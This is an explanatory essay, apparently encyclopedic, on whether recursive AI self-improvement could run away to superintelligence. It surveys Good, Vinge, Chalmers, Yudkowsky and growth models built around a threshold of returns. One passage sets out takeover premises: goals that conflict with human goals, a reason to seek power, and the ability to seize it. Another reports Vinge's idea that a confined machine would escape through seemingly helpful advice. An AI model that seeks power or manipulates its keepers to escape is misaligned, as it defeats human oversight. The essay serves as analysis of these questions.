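# The runaway reaction model of AI development and whether recursive self-improvement could lead to the domination of humans

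## What the runaway reaction model claims

The runaway reaction model is the hypothesis that an artificial intelligence (AI) system able to design better AI systems would start a loop of improvements. Each new system would be a better designer than the last and would find the next improvement sooner, until the series ended in superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. People often add a second claim, that such a system would subjugate its makers. The two claims need different evidence, because a runaway could produce a machine that serves people faithfully, and machines could take power without a runaway. How fast machine ability can grow depends on how hard the next improvement is to find and how much a better system helps in finding it. What a very able system would do to people depends on its aims and the means available to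 it.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, developed the idea over several years. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He left open whether this would bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

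Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gave a more practical sketch. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and a little more money would take them to the baby Newton and beyond. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe progress far faster than in any science before, without specifying a mathematical curve. He guessed the date would be 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, high enough for translation and for searching large stores of information but too low for gifted work, though he thought this unlikely.

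The most widely quoted version came three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, his name for a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make".

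The definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but that is only one improvement. For an explosion to follow, the better machine must also be a better designer, and its help must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Good did not argue for either point in the famous passage, and much of the later dispute is about them.

Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition oddly makes the machine the source of the instructions for controlling it. It also leaves the second claim open, since Good gave no reason in that passage to expect the machine to be either docile or rebellious.

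### Turing and Vinge

Turing had already made the second claim for different reasons. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) imagined thinking machines that would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian novel about a country that has banned machinery for fear of such a takeover. That remark does not involve machines designing their successors, so it is an early version of the takeover idea that does not depend on a runaway reaction.

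The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the two together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to be much faster once greater-than-human minds drove it, and to include the creation of still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He called this point the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working there. Besides AI, he thought that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because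 engineers could not automate the design work that each new generation of chips required.

Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, and thought that Good had described the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also expected confinement to fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He expected that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous designs. In his essay, the process is uncontrollable in large part because it is so fast, which is one reason readers have easily treated the two claims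 as one.

### What improves what

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart et al., 2012), a survey of the subject, uses "runaway reaction" to mean cycles of self-improvement in which each more intelligent generation appears faster than the one before it. This is a stronger condition than recursive self-improvement, which requires only that AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. Recursive self-improvement can happen and still slow down, much as atoms can split in a lump of uranium without setting off a chain reaction.

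Recursive self-improvement, the weaker term, has both strict and loose definitions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened and is not inevitable. Scientific American, reporting the company's position, describes systems that build their successors "with little human input". A laboratory where a few people still choose the research questions would meet the magazine's description but not Anthropic's. AI development can speed up while people are still involved, so the strict definition describes a late stage of the process and is little help in identifying when it begins.

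Another confusion is about what does the improving. In the oldest version of the idea, a single program rewrites its own code. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced interest in self-improvement back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name, and reported that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Critics called this hope the "bootstrap fallacy". The idea of a program rewriting its own code also fits present systems badly, because a modern AI model's abilities depend mostly on billions of numbers set during training, and hardly at all on code that the model could edit. To get a much better model, someone or something normally has to train one.

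General technological acceleration is a different matter again. Vinge cites a recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster progress approaching a "singularity" in human history. As Vinge himself pointed out, von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Medicine, energy and manufacturing could all speed up without any machine designing a better machine. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, offers a way of keeping such theses apart, which he takes from Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the runaway reaction model the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial systems, and it grows through recursive self-improvement. An economist who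 forecasts a jump in output has named another quantity and needs other evidence. The word "singularity" has covered so many of these combinations that, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the field, researchers on AI alignment now make little use of it. (Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its makers or users intend.)

The current debate is mainly about a laboratory whose AI systems do its research. One model helps to write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next model, which then does the same job better. The "self" in self-improvement is the laboratory, or the whole line of models it produces, so no single program has to modify itself. Good made a similar point in 1962, when he remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

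### How a large AI model is made

Whether such a loop can close depends on how people make models today. A large language model, the type of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Researchers first choose its architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. According to Anthropic, all current frontier models use the Transformer architecture. Researchers also collect data, mainly text and computer code. A training program then has the model predict the next fragment of each passage, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months. Later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming, a scoring system grades the attempts, and further training makes the successful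 kinds of attempt more likely.

The inputs are algorithms (the architecture and the training methods), data and computing power, and researchers learn how to combine them by experiment. They can seldom predict from theory which change to a training method will help, so they train small models with and without the change, compare the results, and test promising changes again at a larger scale before an expensive full run. Most of what a laboratory learns comes from this routine. Anthropic describes it as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and says that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart.

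Anthropic divides the human work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and monitoring the training. AI systems already do a good deal of this. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified, but a large gap remains in choosing the goals.

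An AI system could in principle do almost everything in this list that people do at a computer. It could propose a new training method, write the code for it, generate practice problems and grade the answers, launch the small runs and interpret the results. Supplying computing power is harder to automate. AI systems can write software that gets more useful work out of a given chip, and they can help design the next chip, but factories still have to make the chips and power stations have to supply the electricity. Much of the debate therefore focuses on the software loop, which is self-improvement through better algorithms and training methods on a fixed stock of chips. Because it needs no new factories, this loop could be much faster than one that depends on physical production.

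### The premises

The runaway claim, in the form that applies to such a laboratory, rests on four premises.

1. AI can do AI research. AI systems become able to do the work that now limits progress, including the choice of what to try, or enough of it for their contribution to set the pace.
2. Better AI does it better. An improvement in the systems is also an improvement in their ability to find further improvements.
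3. The gains outrun the growing difficulty. Improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but each better system adds more than enough research ability to make up for this.
4. No bottleneck stops the loop. No input such as computing power or experiment time holds progress down however much of the other inputs there is, at least until the systems have become superintelligent.

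If all four premises are true, the self-improvement loop ends in superintelligence. The claim that this superintelligence would dominate people depends on three more premises. None of these three is about speed, and they could equally be true of a system that people had built slowly.

5. The resulting system has goals that conflict with human goals. Its makers have failed to align it, or its goals have changed somewhere in the course of the loop.
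6. It has reason to seek power. Control over resources and over people would help it to reach those goals, whatever exactly they are.
7. It is able to take that power. Its abilities, and the access it has to the world, are enough to overcome the people and institutions that would resist, including any other AI systems on their side.

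## When self-improvement sustains itself and when it dies out

The third premise, that the gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding more, depends on whether a certain number is above 1. The nuclear chain reaction is the best-known process with such a number. When a uranium nucleus splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and others split more nuclei. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called the multiplication factor, k. If k is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, while if k is above 1, each generation is larger. Reactor operators keep k very close to 1. The corresponding number for AI research is relevant only to the claim that self-improvement would run away.

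### The multiplication factor

For AI, k is the number of units of further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to. Let one unit be a gain of one per cent on the software's current level. Suppose a new training method brings a first gain of 10 units and k is 0.7. The improved system produces another 7 units, which lead to 4.9 more, and then 3.4. The twentieth follow-on round yields less than a hundredth of a unit. The total is 10 / (1 − 0.7), or about 33 units, so the loop more than triples the original gain before it dies out.

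With k = 1.1, the early rounds do not look very different: 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.3 units. But the twentieth follow-on round alone yields about 67 units, and the total grows without limit. When k is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 units, which is steady exponential growth because a unit is a percentage of a rising level. Above 1, the percentage rises each round, so growth is faster than exponential. A loop with k below 1 can still achieve a great deal. At k = 0.95, the same first gain leads to a total of 200 units, enough to make the software about seven times as good.

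The comparison with uranium fails in two ways. Physicists can calculate k for a lump of uranium before anyone assembles it, because they can measure how many neutrons a fission releases and how readily nuclei absorb them. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI research, and estimates of k from past progress vary widely. Also, uranium nuclei are much alike, but each round of AI research changes the system that does the next round, so k could rise as AI takes over more of the work or fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. If k began at 1.3 and fell by 0.1 every round, the gains would grow for three rounds, which observers could easily mistake for a runaway, then level off and shrink, for a total of about 119 units.

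### Research that gets harder

To see what k depends on, economists use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995 and that several authors have since applied to AI:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software, for instance the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. R is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much growth increases with added effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. If it is lower, twice the effort gives less than twice the growth, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast good ideas run out. The larger β is, the more each success slows the search for the next.

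The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives an equivalent definition in terms of growth, in which outputs grow at g × r per cent if inputs grow at g per cent. With r = 2, software improves by 10 per cent a year if research effort grows by 5 per cent a year. Human laboratories can keep software improving steadily even when r is low, as long as they keep hiring.

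If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, its growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1, even though more AI researchers are working on it.

In this way, r plays the same role as k. Software that is 1 per cent better supplies 1 per cent more research effort, which in the long run makes software a further r per cent better, then another r² per cent, and so on. Suppose a permanent increase in research effort would, without feedback, eventually put software 10 units ahead. With feedback and r = 0.7, the eventual lead is about 33 units, by the same sum as before. When r is below 1, software in this model still keeps improving forever, but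 at a falling rate.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the same contest with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the next doubling takes only 3 papers and each later one takes 50 per cent more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. Further improvements get harder to find in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the work needed for a doubling grows by more or less than the workforce, which doubles each time. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

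Under the equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and the factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last. With λ = 1 and r = 0.8, the factor is 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases diverge as follows.

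| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 19% longer | about 25 years | about 164 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | about 11% shorter | about 6.3 years | about 8.3 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement and twenty are a millionfold one. Whether the loop speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on λ. If r stays at 1.2 but λ is only 0.5, each doubling takes about 6 per cent less time than the last, and the acceleration is much gentler.

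### What the infinity in the formula means

With r = 1.2 and λ = 1, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the times of infinitely many doublings (1 + 0.89 + 0.79 and so on) add up to about nine times the first. If the first doubling takes a year, software becomes infinitely good under the formula a little over nine years after the start. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and in the Forethought example it comes after eight months.

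No laboratory could follow the formula that far, because people or AI systems still have to train and test each new system on a finite number of chips. By the thirty-first doubling, the software would have to become twice as good in about eleven days, and somewhat later in one second. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He compares the case to physics, where a singularity in a model usefully shows where the model stops being true and some neglected effect takes over. Some limit must take effect before the date when the formula reaches infinity, but the formula doesn't show how high that limit is.

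Human population growth is a real example of this. Davidson and colleagues report that, starting from about 200 million people in the year 0, successive doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A curve through those points soon reaches infinity. It would have matched the actual population fairly well for most of two thousand years, until families became smaller.

A loop that starts above the threshold need not end in superintelligence. Ord lists several ceilings that might stop it, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and the lack of training data on things people seldom write down. Any of these could lie far below the limits of intelligence itself. But a loop might also go through many doublings before it reached a ceiling, and a formula that was accurate for only a few years could still cover an enormous range of ability.

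Some quantities can go to infinity without anything strange happening. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite once the system is 100 per cent reliable on a given set of tasks. A graph of that average would show a singularity even if the system could do nothing else.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that research effort rises one for one with software, as it does when AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which a higher level of the technology goes with a higher growth rate while all outside inputs, such as human staff and computing power, stay fixed. The product of three responses must be greater than 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to more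 capable AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

The last two responses combine into a single number, s, the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by one per cent. The condition is then r × s > 1. Full automation in the simple model means s = 1. If s is 0.5 and r is 1.2, the product is only 0.6, and each doubling takes about 26 per cent longer than the last, whereas with full automation it would take 11 per cent less time. If s is one third, r would have to be above 3. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the response of research effort to additional AI labour equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. If that share were a third, with the rest spent on people and experiments, one per cent more AI labour would raise research effort by about a third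 of one per cent.

The value of s rises as AI takes over more kinds of work, but it falls if the remaining inputs are hard to replace. For example, a thousand AI researchers who must all wait for the same few people to approve their experiments achieve little more than a hundred would.

A similar thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI is good at improving one of two necessary algorithms but not the other. Suppose that each accounts for half the computation. Making the first a hundred times more efficient cuts the total only from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on it could not bring the total below 50. Progress would speed up while the first algorithm mattered and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making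 a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

They also question whether a successful loop would lead to superintelligence. The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. If other skills depend on data that the loop does not supply, algorithms could improve ever faster without a matching acceleration in anything else. Even with the product above 1, the result could be a system that is extraordinarily good at improving training methods but falls well short of superintelligence.

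A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can do so in combination with others. Besides improving software, AI may improve the design of chips and, through robots, their manufacture. Davidson and colleagues say that the r values of such loops add up, so a software loop with an r of 0.7 and a chip-design loop with an r of 0.5 would together have an r of 1.2, enough to sustain improvement. But the combined loop would have to wait for new chips.

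### Speeding up without a runaway

Faster progress alone does not show that a runaway has begun. Progress also speeds up when a laboratory buys more chips or hires more people, neither of which requires any feedback, and when AI takes over from human researchers, whatever the value of r. Davidson and colleagues therefore separate the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster AI-driven research is than the human research it replaces, from acceleration after the changeover. Only the later acceleration depends on whether r is above 1.

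A one-time boost to research effort can greatly improve software even if the process does not sustain itself. Suppose a laboratory's software becomes twice as good every year, and AI suddenly multiplies its research effort by ten, with λ = 1 and r = 0.8. The next doubling takes a little over a month, and each later one takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. Although progress slows from the start, it does not return to its old pace until the software is ten thousand times better, which takes a little under five years. In a milder example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. Whether people have time to react therefore does not depend only on whether the process sustains itself.

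An acceleration will not necessarily die out. Two of the economists behind the condition r × s > 1 consider why it might in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. The possible reasons are shortages of data or computing power, a limit on experiments, or abilities that help with only some algorithms or only with research. The economists did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

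### Two other accounts of the threshold

Two papers from 2026 keep the idea of a threshold but change what it applies to. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" R_AI = χa/σ, named after the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Here a is the boost that a small gain in AI ability could give to later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. σ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If χa and σ are constant, they correspond to λ and β, and R_AI equals r.

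Burtsev does not assume that they are constant, so his threshold describes the process at one moment. In his main scenarios, progress gets harder without limit as a given approach to AI nears exhaustion, so R_AI always ends up below 1, although a new architecture could raise it again. In the simplest version of the model, more money or more researchers make progress faster without changing R_AI, because they speed up the discovery of improvements and the exhaustion of ideas equally. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a runaway.

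His simulations illustrate this with invented parameters. Without feedback, his model reaches human-level general ability after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. In one run R_AI never reaches 1, yet superintelligence comes about 22 years earlier than without feedback. In another, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and drops back before human-level ability, and superintelligence comes after about 25 years. The interval between the two levels shrinks to less than half a year only with far stronger feedback. Nobody has measured the parameters, so the dates have no value as forecasts. But the runs show that whether R_AI crosses 1 is a poor guide to how much feedback contributes in total.

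Burtsev also includes a delay before a gain leads to better research. An additional gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per delay, however productive the research becomes. With R_AI = 1.2 and a delay of six months, it grows by at most 20 per cent every six months, which people could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

He extends the threshold to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Alone, each laboratory's self-improvement would die out. But if both gain 10 units, each then gains 7 from its own work and 4 from the other's, or 11 in all, so the pair has a factor of 1.1 and their improvement sustains itself. Checking one company at a time could therefore miss a runaway.

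Ord's account centres on the delay. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term also used for nuclear chain reactions. In the simple equation, improvement is continuous, so growth always reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. Real AI development moves in steps that each take time. Ord proves that a quantity growing in such steps can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on shrink fast enough, since they add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows forever.

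Whether growth reaches a singularity depends surprisingly little on the size of each step. If the generation times shrink too slowly, there is no singularity even when every step is vastly larger than the last. Suitably diminishing steps can still lead to one if the generation times shrink fast enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the time needed to design and train a new system arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects that even if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will probably not head for a singularity.

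He finds one four-phase sequence plausible. First, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. Second, AI shortens the generation time, and the growth rate climbs. Third, the generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again but much faster than before. Fourth, growth levels off near some ceiling. The second phase would look like the start of a runaway to infinity, and the simple equation might fit it well for as long as it lasted.

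For the simple equation, Ord's dividing line is the same as r = 1. He writes the equation for the absolute rate of change of A, and Ord's own r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does. He disputes what people infer from being above the line. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third, and so on, it would outgrow every exponential but still be finite at every date. Burtsev's number describes the process at a given time, and in principle somebody could estimate it from a few development cycles. The estimate would show whether small gains are growing now, which is the more practical question, but not how long they will keep growing.

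Ord does not conclude that a finite process would be safe. If AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also points out that when A stands for efficiency, as it usually does in these models, better software means more AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips. The equation then describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. To model an explosion in intelligence, it would have to include how much better at research a more intelligent system is.

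## Whether a smarter system is a better designer of systems

In the growth equation, research effort is a quantity of labour. A thousand copies of a competent AI researcher supply a thousand times the effort of one, and if λ is 0.5 they make progress about 32 times as fast. The equation has no separate term for one researcher who is more capable than any of the thousand, although Good's argument was about such a researcher. The premise that better AI is better at AI research, which only the runaway claim relies on, therefore needs its own defence. Comparing the thousand copies with the one more capable researcher is a good way to test it, because anyone with enough chips can copy a program, but making one more capable takes a discovery.

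### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated Good's reasoning more carefully. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

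The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain on a computer has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of a competent researcher is no more capable than the original. A laboratory with no other method could make a thousand copies of the researcher but not a more capable one, unless the copies found another method. Chalmers thinks they might, and he expects ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible anyway.

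The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in 2012 that no method is extendible if P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only moderately, as a polynomial, with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. A computer can quickly check a school timetable for clashes, but finding a timetable without clashes may take vastly longer with every few courses added. If P and NP differ, no improvement will produce a program that solves every problem in NP quickly.

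Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, agree that P and NP probably differ, but reply that McDermott asks too much of an extendible method. In his formal version, each improved program must solve every problem in a hard class up to a size that grows with each step. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform people by a wide margin, and people cannot solve the hardest timetabling problems either. Muehlhauser and Salamon expect an explosion because several paths could lead to one, much as evolution produced eyes by several paths, and they do not assume that technology grows exponentially. Their reply refutes the claim that extendible methods are impossible, but it does not establish how much each extension would help with the next, which the last step of Chalmers's argument depends on.

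Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some ratio. He argues that it can then build a system that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, that this system can do the same, and so on until the series reaches AI++. He assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first maker. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

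Chalmers suggests that opponents would do best to attack this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries a journal published on his article concentrated on it. His own argument for it is brief. He thinks a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent, and points out that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had training, colleagues and a problem that was ready to be solved. Comparing him with a thousand competent mathematicians would also be a harder test than comparing him with one average person.

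Whether gains in intelligence are "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that four successive systems score 100, 200, 400 and 800, each double the one before. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the scores into about 6.6, 7.6, 8.6 and 9.6, and the gains shrink from 15 per cent to 13 and then 12, so the same systems satisfy the thesis on one scale but not on the other. Chalmers acknowledges this, and restricts the argument to scales that agree well enough with an intuitive sense of how intelligent a system is. Intuition is a weak basis for a claim about ratios, since few people have any intuition about whether one system is 10 or 20 per cent more intelligent than another.

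Chalmers groups the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from building on itself: humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish. He finds it unlikely that evolution has just reached a ceiling, and takes diminishing returns most seriously. Correlation obstacles would arise if a self-improving ability did not improve other important abilities along with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, including disasters, resource shortages, and decisions by people or machines not to build a successor. Chalmers thinks such decisions are the most likely obstacle to an explosion. For example, an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating a more intelligent successor would be against its own interests.

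### Evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system improves its thinking by using it to obtain more computing power or better algorithms. He was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution, the one known case of a rise to human intelligence, shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns.

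Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the last, the second interval should have been far longer. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a mutation that made it more efficient could have led to a smaller brain that did the same work. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy.

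Yudkowsky adds an argument from population genetics. A single new mutation that gives its bearer a small fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the time is about 875 generations. If later mutations had brought only tiny benefits, most would have disappeared and the rest would have spread extremely slowly, so human intelligence could hardly have gone on rising as it did.

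Evolution, however, improved brains from outside. To estimate what self-improvement would do, Yudkowsky asks what happens when intelligence itself supplies the effort that natural selection used to supply. If steady selection raised intelligence at a constant rate, then once effort is proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. In the growth equation with λ = 1, this is the borderline case of r = 1. Growth would be faster than exponential only if the same selection pressure had produced larger gains over time. Brain size did increase somewhat faster in later periods, but Yudkowsky thinks that selection had probably come to favour brains more strongly, in which case the returns to constant pressure may have been no better than linear. The fossils are thus good evidence that self-improvement would not stall early, but much weaker evidence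 that it would run away.

The difficulty of making improvements may not rise and fall for human engineers and AI systems as it did for evolution. Yudkowsky expects them to find improvement easier than evolution did at every stage, because they can plan ahead and make many changes at once. Natural selection, by contrast, has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is no use to an animal. But he accepts that a stretch that was easy for evolution could still be hard for them compared with what came before.

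Yudkowsky also raises a serious objection to his own case. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language and writing, which let many people add to a common stock of knowledge. A species can cross that threshold only once. If most of the gain came from crossing it, evolution is weak evidence of what a still better brain would achieve, and the comparison favours the thousand researchers who share their results. Yudkowsky imagines the reply that chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing knowledge would probably still not understand linear algebra, even in a million years. On that view, communication multiplies an ability that individuals must already have. Both explanations fit the history, because larger brains and richer communication developed together.

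Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the same contest into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort applied to making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the design work on itself, its optimization power rises with its intelligence, so progress speeds up as long as recalcitrance rises more slowly than optimization power. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low around human level, for instance if a single missing insight had held the system back. David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom and Chalmers both fail to justify the growth they assume.

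The ratio states the disagreement clearly, but the weighting by quality hides the difficult part. To count a thousand competent researchers and one better researcher in the same numerator, someone must first decide how many competent researchers the better one is worth.

### Numbers, speed and ability

How many copies of a competent AI researcher it would take to match one abler researcher depends on the task. Suppose a laboratory wants to test a thousand settings of a training program, and each test takes one researcher a day. A thousand copies would finish in a day, and to match them the abler researcher would have to pick the best setting on its first try. Now suppose progress requires an unusual idea, which a competent researcher has a one in a million chance of finding in a year and the abler researcher a one in ten chance. Even if their attempts were independent, the thousand copies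 together would have only about a one in a thousand chance. Copies of one program might well make the same mistakes, which would lower the chance further.

Yudkowsky's real-world example is a 1999 internet chess match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team called The World. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. The team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and conceded that this made the match substantially weaker evidence. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov. A thousand AI copies would all be competent and could pass on a skill by copying data, whereas the chess players had to explain their ideas in words.

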